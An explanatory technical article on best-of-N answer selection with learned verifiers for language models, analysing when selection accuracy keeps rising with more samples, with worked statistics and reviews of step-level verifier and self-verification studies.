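# Imperfect learned verifiers whose selection accuracy keeps rising with more samples

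## How does a verifier choose among many answers, and what does it mean for its accuracy to keep rising?

Best-of-N is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The model, called the generator, separately writes N candidates, each a complete answer to the same problem with its reasoning. A second model, the verifier, scores every candidate, and the system submits the one with the top score. The candidates differ because the generator picks its words partly at random, so a generator that fails on its first try may succeed on its fifth or its five-hundredth.

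Some tasks can be checked mechanically. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a test suite can check a computer program, though less reliably. Most tasks have no such check, so the verifier is a trained model that works without the true answer and makes mistakes. A wrong candidate that it accepts or scores highly is a false positive. In many published experiments, these mistakes limit best-of-N, and accuracy levels off or drops past some number of candidates. A few setups have kept improving over hundreds or thousands of candidates, including a step-level verifier that OpenAI tested on up to 1,860 per problem, and it isn't obvious what makes them different.

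The usual baseline is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which needs no verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method, which samples many candidates and submits the most common final answer. This works when correct reasoning leads to one answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. It fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and more samples then make that answer more likely to win. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, conclude that voting accuracy levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. They extend this conclusion to selection by learned scores, which seems too hasty. A verifier's score need not follow how often an answer appears, so a rare correct candidate can still be selected.

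### Three kinds of verifier

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whole solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early one at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which also introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the label. Such labels take almost no effort to produce, but they are slightly noisy because a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning is still labelled correct.

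A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label each line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, then trained a verifier to estimate the probability that each step is correct. The solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so one doubtful step is enough to keep it from being chosen. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

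The third kind, the generative verifier, writes out a check before it gives a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to comment on a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes". Because the written checks vary, they could run 32 checks on one candidate and average the scores. In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and buys three streaming services at $10 each, with 20% off two of them. The candidate solution counts $8 for the discounted pair instead of $16. A verifier that only outputs a number gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier worked through the step, found the missing $8, and gave it 0.0015. When the generator itself does the checking, this is called self-verification.

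These categories overlap, as *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) shows. "Outcome" and "process" describe what the verifier judges, and "generative" describes the form of its judgement, so a generative verifier can judge outcomes, steps or both.

### Why more candidates usually stop helping

Best-of-N submits the candidate with the highest score, so a single bad mistake by the verifier can decide the result. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is wrong but gets a near-perfect score. The chance that at least one such candidate appears is about 1% among 10 samples and about 63% among 1,000. Larger samples also contain more correct candidates, so the result depends on whether the correct or the wrong candidates have the higher scores in their upper tail. Still, if a verifier has even a few serious blind spots, selection accuracy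 would ordinarily be expected to fall as N grows.

In Cobbe and colleagues' first experiments, a 6-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy rose as they increased the number of candidates to 400, then started to fall. They attributed the fall to the search turning up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They also found that a vote among the top-scored candidates was more accurate than choosing the highest-scored one. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates and about the top 30 of 3,200, which fits the idea that the highest score alone is an unreliable guide.

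Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, reported a related failure in a different procedure, where the verifier scores unfinished solutions at every step and the generator continues only from the highest-scoring few. On GSM8K, search with a PRM beat plain repeated sampling by more than 20 points when each produced one finished solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and by 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, search with an outcome-trained verifier lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

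This is weaker evidence against best-of-N than it first looks. Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct, regardless of which one a verifier would have submitted. Their search lost ground because the verifier discarded every promising partial solution, whereas best-of-N discards nothing until the end. In a more relevant test, they gave the verifier more and more partial solutions to choose from at a single selection stage. The verifier's success at keeping a good one improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse.

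### Three curves that look alike

The literature plots at least three quantities against N, and papers often describe all of them as "scaling".

Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of all problems on which the submitted candidate is correct. Conditional selection accuracy is the share answered correctly among only those problems that have at least one correct candidate. Since no verifier can pick a correct candidate from a pool without one, the three fit together exactly:

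$$\text{best-of-}N\text{ accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{conditional selection accuracy}$$

Coverage cannot fall as N grows. If the generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a problem it solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one correct candidate among 100 and near certainty among 1,000. Coverage is also an upper limit on selection accuracy. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proves this by observing that the correctness of the selected candidate (0 or 1) is at most that of the best candidate in the pool on every problem, and therefore also on average. Raising the limit requires better candidates or more of them, since a better verifier can only bring accuracy closer to it.

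Now take 200 problems and compare a small N with a large one.

| | Small N | Large N |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% (120 problems) | 90% (180 problems) |
| Conditional selection accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Best-of-N accuracy | 54% (108 problems) | 67.5% (135 problems) |

Best-of-N accuracy rises by 13.5 points even though the verifier picks correctly from a smaller share of the pools that contain a right answer. With coverage at 90%, conditional selection accuracy would have to drop below 60% for best-of-N accuracy to fall below its starting value of 54%. The gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy also grows, from 6 points to 22.5, so a widening gap does not by itself mean that more candidates are lowering accuracy.

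The drop from 90% to 75% does not necessarily mean that the verifier is doing worse on any problem. It may still get 108 of the original 120 right, along with 27 of the 60 that now have a correct candidate. The generator rarely solves most of those 60, so their correct candidates are mixed in with many wrong ones, and a lower success rate on them is unsurprising. But the totals would be the same if the verifier now got 20 of those 108 wrong and 47 of the 60 new ones right. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to track individual problems as N grows.

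Real curves can look much like this, only flatter. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 candidates per problem from a small Llama 3 model on 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 candidates, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They selected answers by majority voting and by two methods that used a reward model, and the largest accuracy gain was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing these figures by coverage gives a conditional selection accuracy of about 49% at 100 candidates and 42% at 10,000. Selection therefore improved slightly or barely changed when measured by overall accuracy, but got markedly worse when measured by conditional accuracy.

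Newer models have not closed the gap. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between coverage and the accuracy of a recent self-verification method still widens as N grows. The paper's own selection method did better, but still ended an average of 14.3 points below coverage with 128 candidates per problem. The paper also cites Terminal-Bench 4, a test of AI agents, where going from one attempt to five raises coverage by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 points for Fable 5.1, gains that a perfect selector could turn entirely into accuracy.

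Some papers use a close variant of the conditional measure. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports selection accuracy only on problems with at least one correct and at least one wrong candidate. This excludes problems where every candidate is correct, on which the verifier cannot fail. If there are any such problems and the verifier makes any mistakes on the rest, the reported figure is lower than conditional selection accuracy. Multiplying this figure by coverage does not give best-of-N accuracy.

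So "keeps rising" can be a modest claim or a strong one, depending on what rises. Coverage depends only on the generator. Rising best-of-N accuracy means that the verifier turns enough of the new coverage into correct submissions, even if it does so for a shrinking share. Rising conditional selection accuracy is the strongest claim, because the verifier must pick better even as harder problems enter the count. It also guarantees that best-of-N accuracy rises, since coverage never falls. Once coverage levels off near its limit, best-of-N accuracy can keep rising only if conditional selection accuracy does too.

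### Drawing the curves from one pool

Researchers rarely draw fresh candidates for every point on such a curve. They generate one large pool per problem, score it once, and estimate what would have happened with fewer candidates by taking subsets. Brown and colleagues drew 100 random subsets at each size and averaged the results. For coverage there is an exact shortcut. If c of the n candidates in the pool are correct, the chance that a random subset of size k contains at least one of them is

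$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, worked out the counterpart for a verifier. Sort the N candidates in the pool from highest score to lowest, numbering them from 0, and let αᵢ be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{best-of-}k = w_0\alpha_0 + w_1\alpha_1 + \dots + w_{N-k}\,\alpha_{N-k}, \qquad w_i = \binom{N-1-i}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

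The weight wᵢ is the share of all subsets of size k in which candidate i ranks highest. The other k − 1 members of such a subset must come from the N − 1 − i candidates ranked below i, and the first binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose them. Averaging the result over problems gives one point on the curve.

The paper's example ranks ten candidates by score, with correct answers in positions 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and asks for best-of-4. Of the 210 possible subsets of four, the top candidate is selected from 84, and the correct ones at positions 2, 3 and 5 are selected from 35, 20 and 4. Position 7 is never selected because only two candidates rank below it. The correct selections total 143 of 210, or 68.1%, while coverage at the same size is 97.6%. The formula assumes that no two scores are equal, but two candidates in this example, one wrong and one correct, tie at 0.2. Swapping them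 would raise the estimate to 71.0%. The tie matters little with ten candidates, but a verifier that gives many candidates the same top score needs a stated rule for breaking ties.

The estimate becomes less reliable as k approaches the size of the pool. In the formula, the top-ranked candidate alone has a weight of k/N. With a pool of 1,860, that is about 5% at k = 100 and 54% at k = 1,000. At k = 1,860 it is 100%, so the estimate for a problem depends entirely on whether that one candidate is right. The usual error bands don't show this problem, because large subsets of the same pool share most of their members and tend to give similar results. At the full pool size there is only one subset, so there is no spread to plot. Lightman and colleagues showed the variation across subsamples only up to 1,000 of their 1,860 candidates. Hosseini and colleagues took a safer approach and stopped their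 main curves at k = 64, though they had 128 candidates.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on another type of language model, gives worst-case 95% margins of error for coverage. On 500 problems, the margin is ±1.9 percentage points with 128 candidates per problem and k = 32, and ±2.9 points with 32 candidates and k = 16. The paper recommends a candidate pool two to four times as large as k. By the same worst-case calculation, the margin when k equals the pool size is about ±4.4 points on 500 problems and about ±18 points on a 30-problem competition exam. These last two figures also apply to best-of-N accuracy, since at that size each measure is based on one yes-or-no result per problem.

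Neighbouring points on a curve also reuse the same candidates, so a smooth rise at the right-hand end is much weaker evidence than a series of independent confirmations. A few lucky or unlucky top-ranked candidates can shift that whole end of the curve. The method fails once k exceeds the number of candidates drawn. For coverage, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists in that case.

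## What did the step-level verifier tested on 1,860 samples show?

Lightman and colleagues published the 1,860-sample test in May 2023. Their step-level verifier scored 78.2% on 500 competition problems by choosing among 1,860 answers per problem from a version of GPT-4. That score is long out of date. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured 79.2% on the same problems for a single answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The 2023 test still matters here because it compared two kinds of verifier on the same very large pools of answers, and the step-level verifier's lead grew as the pools grew.

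### How the test worked

All the models in the main experiment began as the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict text. Lightman and colleagues trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, then made a generator, a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model (ORM) from it. The generator's last round of training was meant only to make it put each step of a solution on its own line. It stayed fixed after that, so the differences in the results come from how the system chose among the answers.

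To train the PRM, human labellers judged about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI released these labels as PRM800K. The PRM learned from each solution only up to its first wrong step, so step labels added information beyond an outcome label only for wrong solutions, where they marked the first mistake. The ORM's labels came from an automatic check of the final answer.

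The problems came from MATH. To have enough problems for labelling, the team moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept a random 500 for testing. The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of those 500 problems, or 930,000 in all.

The PRM's score for a solution is the product of its step probabilities, and settling on that rule involved two choices. Labellers could mark a step as neutral, for example when it was valid but subtly misleading, and neutral could count as correct or as wrong. The lowest step score could also replace the product. The team tried all four combinations with 1,860 candidates:

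| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as correct | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst variants differ by only four problems out of 500. Multiplying the step scores creates a small bias against long solutions, since 30 steps at 0.99 each give 0.74 while 10 give 0.90. A later paper, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), multiplies the step scores for some of its verifiers and takes the lowest score for others.

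### The gap that widened

With all 1,860 candidates, the PRM chose a correct solution on 78.2% of problems (391), the ORM on 72.4% (362), and majority voting on 69.6% (348). The PRM led at every number of candidates, and its lead over both grew as the number rose. The 78.2% comes from the best of the four scoring variants, but the worst would still have beaten the ORM by 5 points.

Luck in the problems or the candidates is unlikely to explain the final gap. Both verifiers chose from the same candidates, so an unlucky pool would have hurt both. Even if exactly one of the two was right on 200 of the 500 problems, which would be a lot of disagreement, a net lead of 29 problems would be about two standard errors. With less disagreement, it would be more. This doesn't rule out luck in training, since the comparison is between one PRM and one ORM.

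Lightman and colleagues also tried a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. This did not noticeably improve on taking the PRM's top-scoring candidate. Voting had helped Cobbe and colleagues' outcome-trained verifier, so the PRM's top score seems to have been more reliable than that verifier's.

The PRM's curve rose, and the ORM's overall curve still finished nearly 3 points above majority voting. The only reported decline was a slight one on the easiest problems.

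They found this by sorting the 500 problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them. The PRM beat the ORM in every fifth. Extra candidates helped most in the hardest fifth, as expected, since a correct solution there may be one in hundreds. In the easiest fifth, the ORM got slightly worse as N grew because the larger pools contained wrong solutions that it scored too highly, while the PRM held steady on the same pools.

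This breakdown is more informative about the verifiers than the headline figure. The paper doesn't report coverage, so one can't calculate conditional selection accuracy for the whole test, and an unknown part of the PRM's rise comes from new coverage. On the easiest problems, though, nearly every pool should contain a correct solution even at small N, so best-of-N accuracy is practically the same as conditional selection accuracy. By that measure, the ORM's choices got worse and the PRM's did not. In the harder fifths, new coverage could have hidden a similar weakness in the ORM. However, each fifth has only 100 problems, and steady accuracy on easy problems is a weaker result than rising accuracy would be.

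### A rare success and a false positive

One of the problems asks for the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which is −√3. The worked solutions from Lightman and colleagues apply several trigonometric identities in an order that is far from obvious. The generator succeeded on 0.1% of its tries, or about two of the 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. Majority voting could hardly have found the answer with so few correct samples. Lightman and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often the PRM ranks such a rare correct solution first.

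The paper also includes mistakes that the PRM missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Alice has 5 choices and Bob then has 6, so there are 30 equally likely exchanges. The generator counted five ways to swap balls of the same colour, one for each colour, which gives a probability of 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag has two balls of the colour she moved, and returning either one works, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3.

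The PRM accepted the miscounted step. No other step lowered the product of the step scores, so this one missed error was enough to produce a false positive. The generator solves this problem 18.5% of the time, so a pool of 1,860 samples should hold about 340 correct solutions. The false positive makes the PRM get the problem wrong only if it scores higher than all of them. The PRM also missed other errors, including a claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10. Its accuracy still kept rising with more samples.

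### Changing only the kind of supervision

The 5.8-point gap between the PRM and the ORM can't be attributed to step labels alone, because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set had 100 random solutions per problem, was about ten times larger than the PRM's and did not overlap with it. The PRM's set consisted mostly of wrong solutions that earlier versions of the PRM had rated highly. The labels also differed in quality, since final-answer labels count some solutions with bad reasoning as correct. Lightman and colleagues tried training the ORM on the PRM's solutions mixed with random ones, but found no improvement.

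They therefore ran a second, smaller experiment in which only the supervision changed. The models in it resembled GPT-4 but had about 200 times less pretraining compute. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM took over as the labeller and marked a step as wrong whenever it gave the "negative" label a probability above 20%. The team drew between 1 and 200 solutions per training problem from a small generator and trained three verifiers on each resulting set:

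- One learned from the large PRM's step labels, up to the first wrong step.
- One learned from a single label per solution, "correct" only if the large PRM had passed every step.
- One learned from a single label per solution, based on the final answer.

With 500 candidates per test problem, the verifier trained on step labels was clearly the most accurate at every training set size. The team then compared the three verifiers with the most training data across a wide range of N, averaging three training runs for each. Even when the large PRM labeled only whole solutions, its labels worked noticeably better than final-answer labels.

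This design separates two effects that the main experiment mixed together. The second and third verifiers differ in who judges the solution, so the gap between them measures how much accuracy is lost by rewarding right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The first and second have the same judge, so their gap comes from training on the location of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues consider the second verifier the fairer comparison for the PRM, since they think MATH has unusually many right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The PRM, which is trained on step labels, outperforms both other verifiers.

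The labeller was itself a PRM, so a small verifier that learns from its labels may also learn its blind spots, such as the miscounted balls. Those blind spots should hurt only the two verifiers that used its labels, yet those two did better than the one that used true final answers. The small experiment is good evidence that step labels make a better verifier. It is less informative about decline, because the paper reports which verifier was more accurate and doesn't describe any of the three as getting worse with more candidates.

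### Why step labels might help

Lightman and colleagues explain their result by credit assignment, which means working out which part of a solution caused a wrong answer. A verifier trained on outcome labels has to do this itself. Those labels also provide little information on hard problems, because most solutions go wrong somewhere. If the generator solves a problem 2% of the time, the label "wrong" on a random solution carries about 0.03 bits of information. The position of the first mistake carries about 3.3 bits if it is equally likely to be in any of ten steps.

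In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared step and outcome supervision on grade-school mathematics and found similar final accuracy, which seems to conflict with the advantage for step supervision in the 2023 paper. The 2023 paper attributes the difference to the amount of data. In its small-scale results, a small amount of step supervision also performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage of step labels appears as their number grows.

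The argument explains why a PRM should be more accurate for a given number of labelled solutions. It doesn't directly explain why the PRM should stay accurate among the highest-scoring solutions in a pool of 1,860, and best-of-N picks the top-scoring one. A plausible reason is that an outcome-trained verifier learns general signs of a successful solution, and a few of the thousands of wrong candidates will show all of those signs. The experiments did not test this.

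### Newer exams

MATH problems circulate online, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them during training. To check this, Lightman and colleagues ran the verifiers on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take, and on two mathematics contests, AMC10 and AMC12. All the questions dated from after the model's training data. Each method chose from 100 candidates:

| | PRM | ORM | Majority voting | Questions |
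|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% | 45 |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 60 |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 45 |
| AMC10/12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% | 84 |
| All | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% | 234 |

The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the counts in its table add up to 234.

The PRM came first on every exam, including two in subjects other than mathematics, so its advantage carried over to new questions. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the contests. The test used only one value of N, so it can't show whether the PRM's lead on these questions also grows with more samples.

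### Later step-level verifiers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that beyond roughly 64 to 256 candidates, reward model errors dominate and accuracy levels off or falls. The 2023 PRM was tested on 1,860 samples, far beyond that range. Later PRM papers often test fewer candidates than the range covers, so they are a poor test of whether the 2023 result replicates.

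Some papers report results for only eight candidates. In *SCAN* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K averaged 69.3% across several mathematics benchmarks, against 68.7% for majority voting. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similarly small difference between two 72-billion-parameter verifiers: the PRM scored 69.3%, and a model that scores whole solutions reached 68.9%. With eight candidates, even a large difference in the upper tail would barely show.

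Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, went up to 64 candidates on the same 500 MATH problems, using three generators of different strength. Their results include PRMs that rise, stay flat and fall:

| PRM | Generator (accuracy on one try) | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | Mistral-7B (9.6%) | 19.4% | 25.2% | 30.2% |
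| RLHFlow, Mistral data | Llama-3.1-8B (44.6%) | 51.8% | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | Llama-3.1-70B (63.2%) | 68.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.1-70B (63.2%) | 66.4% | 65.8% | 65.6% |

The first two rows show the same PRM, which gains almost 11 points with the weak generator and nothing with the stronger one. A generator that is right 9.6% of the time gains a lot of coverage between 4 and 64 candidates, so the steep rise in the first row doesn't necessarily mean that the PRM is a better judge of Mistral's solutions. The small declines in the table are within the noise for 500 problems. There was a clearer decline with AutoPSV, a method that labels steps automatically with the help of an outcome-trained verifier. With the 70B generator, its PRM fell from 65.4% at 16 candidates to 62.4% at 64, slightly below the generator's accuracy on a single try.

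Yuan and colleagues also weaken the case that step labels are essential. Their best PRM learned to score steps from outcome labels alone, and it had the highest average among the verifiers they compared. Extra training on step labels did not improve it. They warn against reading too much into this, because their step labels came from a noisy automatic procedure, whereas humans labeled the steps in PRM800K.

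*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to repeating the 2023 comparison, with several PRMs and an ORM built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. With a Mistral generator, most of the PRMs kept improving up to 64 candidates, while the ORM did not. With a DeepSeek generator, accuracy on MATH rose little between 4 and 64 candidates, and the paper reports that large numbers of candidates brought in wrong answers with high scores. The ORM was very strong on GSM8K with the DeepSeek generator. The advantage of step-level scoring therefore depended on the generator and the problems.

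Voting also helps some later PRMs more than it helped the one from 2023. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) combined PRM scores with answer counts across 128 candidates, and this combination beat both majority voting and a standard PRM-based vote in all the paper's tests on MATH. On GSMPlus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the combination gave no improvement in two of three settings because majority voting was much weaker there.

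The most recent of these PRM studies reports the worst results for PRM800K. Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on a fifth of the dataset and averaged its accuracy over five values of N from 8 to 128, so the average doesn't show how accuracy changed with N. Selecting with the PRM beat a single try for five of the six generators. For the sixth, a Qwen3 model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it averaged 46.0%, compared with 51.6% for a single try. A verifier trained only on outcome labels averaged 73.9% across the six generators, compared with the PRM's 69.1%, though it was trained on a different dataset. The paper points out that newer reasoning models often correct their own mistakes partway through. PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake, so they don't cover successful corrections, which may partly explain the PRM's weaker results.

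Some recent experiments with other kinds of reward models use very large pools. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, drew 10,000 responses for each pairing of a problem and a generator, and found that selection by learned reward models often improves slowly, levels off or gets worse. *Whether or Where?*, by Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), used smaller pools of 256 answers per problem on MATH-500 and GSM8K to test four reward models that score whole solutions. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported decline. When one of the models saw only the answer, its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. Evidently, a verifier that doesn't score individual steps can select from 256 candidates without a clear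 decline in accuracy, at least on these two benchmarks.

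## How can drawing more answers make a model better at checking its own?

The step-level verifier of 2023 learned from about 800,000 human labels, but Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, trained no verifier. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, write 200 candidates per problem and check each one itself. This self-verification beat majority voting on all four of their benchmarks. They also reported that the model picked correctly more often as the pool grew, even when they counted only problems that had a correct candidate in the pool, an effect they called implicit scaling. Rising conditional selection accuracy of this sort is the strongest kind of claim a best-of-N curve can support.

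### From 200 candidates to one answer

The procedure uses only prompts. The model checks each of the 200 candidates 50 separate times, and each check ends in a yes or no on whether the final answer is correct. A candidate's score is the share of checks it passes.

Each check is a long conversation. The model first splits the candidate solution into lemmas, which are small self-contained claims, and rewrites it as a theorem with proofs, giving it the benefit of the doubt. It then reads the new version line by line and lists suspicious claims. For each claim, it works out whether the final answer depends on it and tries to prove it. If the proof fails, the model tries to prove a corrected version. The candidate fails only if the correction changes the final answer or breaks the whole approach. Zhao and colleagues chose this format because they think free-flowing reasoning is good for finding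 an answer but hard to check.

When the three top-scoring candidates are within 5 percentage points of one another and disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs. For each pair, it looks for the point where the two solutions diverge and decides which is correct at that point. It repeats each comparison 100 times, and the candidate that wins the most pairings becomes the submission.

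All this checking is expensive. One check takes about 13,000 tokens on AIME, an invitational mathematics exam for American high-school students, so the 10,000 checks for one question use about 130 million tokens, which cost about $650 at the prices of the time. On the other benchmarks, the team first checked each candidate 10 times, dropped those that scored below 20%, and kept at most 15 candidates for any one final answer. This cut the cost by about 70%, to about $200 per question. Using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks reduced it to about $12.

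### Results with 200 candidates

The MATH problems are the same 500 that Lightman and colleagues used. LiveBench is a benchmark built from puzzles and recent contest questions. The table shows the number of questions solved, and its last column is self-verification divided by coverage.

| | One try | Majority voting | Self-verification | Coverage | Conditional selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
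| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 | 94% |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 | 82% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 | 71% |

Majority voting could not have caught up by using more samples. With 1,000 candidates it solved 3, 460, 120 and 73 questions.

Each result comes from a single run, and the four leads are not equally convincing. The two LiveBench leads, of 17 and 22 questions, are about two standard errors even if the two methods disagreed on as many questions as their totals allow. The 7-question lead on MATH could be luck if they disagreed often. The AIME lead is only 4 questions, although the score doubled. Even if self-verification solved all four questions that voting solved, a 4 to 0 split on the rest would happen by chance one time in eight. LiveBench Math also draws on AIME 2024, so the two benchmarks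 may share some questions.

The paper mainly compared self-verification with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, whose published scores correspond to 7, 428, 131 and 95 correct answers on the four benchmarks. When Zhao and colleagues ran o1-preview themselves, it scored lower than published on AIME (26% instead of 44%) but higher on LiveBench Reasoning (77% instead of 67%). Self-verification scored 69% on LiveBench Reasoning, so whether it beat o1-preview on that one benchmark depends on which o1-preview score is used.

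Flash gained less from checking its own candidates. It beat majority voting by 5 to 3 on AIME, 445 to 440 on MATH and 104 to 92 on LiveBench Math, and tied at 84 on LiveBench Reasoning. When Flash checked Pro's candidates, the combination solved 456 MATH questions, four fewer than majority voting among them. The paper nevertheless says this combination matched or exceeded majority voting on every benchmark.

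Pro's results also varied a lot within LiveBench. On Web-of-Lies puzzles, where the task is to work out who is lying, it solved 45 of 49 questions, compared with 37 for majority voting. On spatial puzzles it solved only 21 of 45, although 43 had a correct answer among the candidates. It lost to majority voting on one subtask, solving 10 of 44 olympiad questions to majority voting's 11. Each of these questions contains a proof with the formulas removed, and the answer is a list of numbers showing which formula goes in each gap. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to this format, since a list such as "19, 32, 20" makes little sense as the statement of a theorem.

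### Why a larger pool might help

Zhao and colleagues found that conditional selection accuracy rose as the number of candidates, N, grew, with the number of checks per candidate held fixed. They had expected it to fall, because every extra wrong candidate is another chance for a false positive.

Their explanation is that correct solutions differ in quality. Some reach the right answer but skip a difficult step or make an error that doesn't affect the answer, and the verifier may reject them for that. A larger pool is more likely to contain at least one correct solution without such flaws, and best-of-N needs only one.

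For these curves the team left out the pairwise tie-break, so the model judged every candidate alone and checked each one exactly as well at N = 200 as at N = 2. This section's title question is therefore slightly misleading, and so is the conference summary in which Zhao and colleagues wrote that self-verification "becomes easier" with a larger pool. A larger pool may instead improve the best correct candidate relative to the best wrong one.

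A made-up problem shows how this can work. Suppose 3% of a generator's candidates are correct and clean, and score 0.95. Another 27% are correct but sloppy, and score 0.6. Persuasive wrong candidates make up 20% and score 0.8, and the remaining 50% are obviously wrong and score 0.3. The verifier picks correctly if the pool contains a clean candidate, or if it contains a sloppy correct one and no persuasive wrong one. The chance of this is

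$$\text{best-of-}N\text{ accuracy} = (1 - 0.97^N) + (0.77^N - 0.5^N)$$

and coverage is 1 − 0.7^N. Dividing the first by the second gives conditional selection accuracy:

| N | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N accuracy | 30% | 38% | 33% | 46% | 78% | 95% |
| Conditional selection accuracy | 100% | 46% | 34% | 46% | 78% | 95% |

At first the verifier picks persuasive wrong candidates, because they are much more common than clean correct ones. Once the pool is large enough to contain a clean correct candidate, the verifier picks that instead. Selection accuracy can therefore rise with more samples even if the verifier isn't accurate on average. In this example, the verifier scores a persuasive wrong candidate above nine out of ten correct ones.

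Accuracy keeps rising in the example because no wrong answer scores above 0.95. If a few rare wrong answers scored higher, accuracy would eventually fall as more samples were drawn. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes this problem in trained verifiers that score a solution without writing out a check. So whether a larger pool helps correct solutions more than wrong ones depends on the verifier and the problems.

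### One correct answer in 200

One of the paper's examples is Problem 11 of the AIME exam, where only one of the 200 candidates gave the correct answer, 601. Another 124 gave the answer 1, so majority voting selected it. In the checks, the candidate with 601 scored 98%, while no candidate with the answer 1 scored above 36%.

This is impressive selection. The wrong answer had 124 chances to produce a false positive and never came close.

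The larger pool helped on this problem because it contained a correct answer at all, which is a gain in coverage, not implicit scaling. The pool had only one correct solution, so there was no choice between a sloppy one and a clean one. Zhao and colleagues use the problem to argue that verification can find rare correct answers that voting will always miss. They also report that overall accuracy on AIME follows a power law in the number of candidates, and that the main limit there is how rarely the model produces a correct solution. But 11 solvable questions provide very little data for fitting a power law.

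### What the rising curves leave out

Conditional selection accuracy is 100% at N = 1 by definition, because the measure then counts only problems whose single candidate is correct. With an imperfect verifier, accuracy has to fall from there. A curve that rises throughout must therefore start after this initial fall, which Zhao and colleagues don't mention when they say accuracy increases with N. In the made-up example, accuracy falls sharply between N = 1 and N = 10 and then rises, so a curve starting at N = 10 would show only the rise. A larger pool can thus make selection easier only beyond some pool size.

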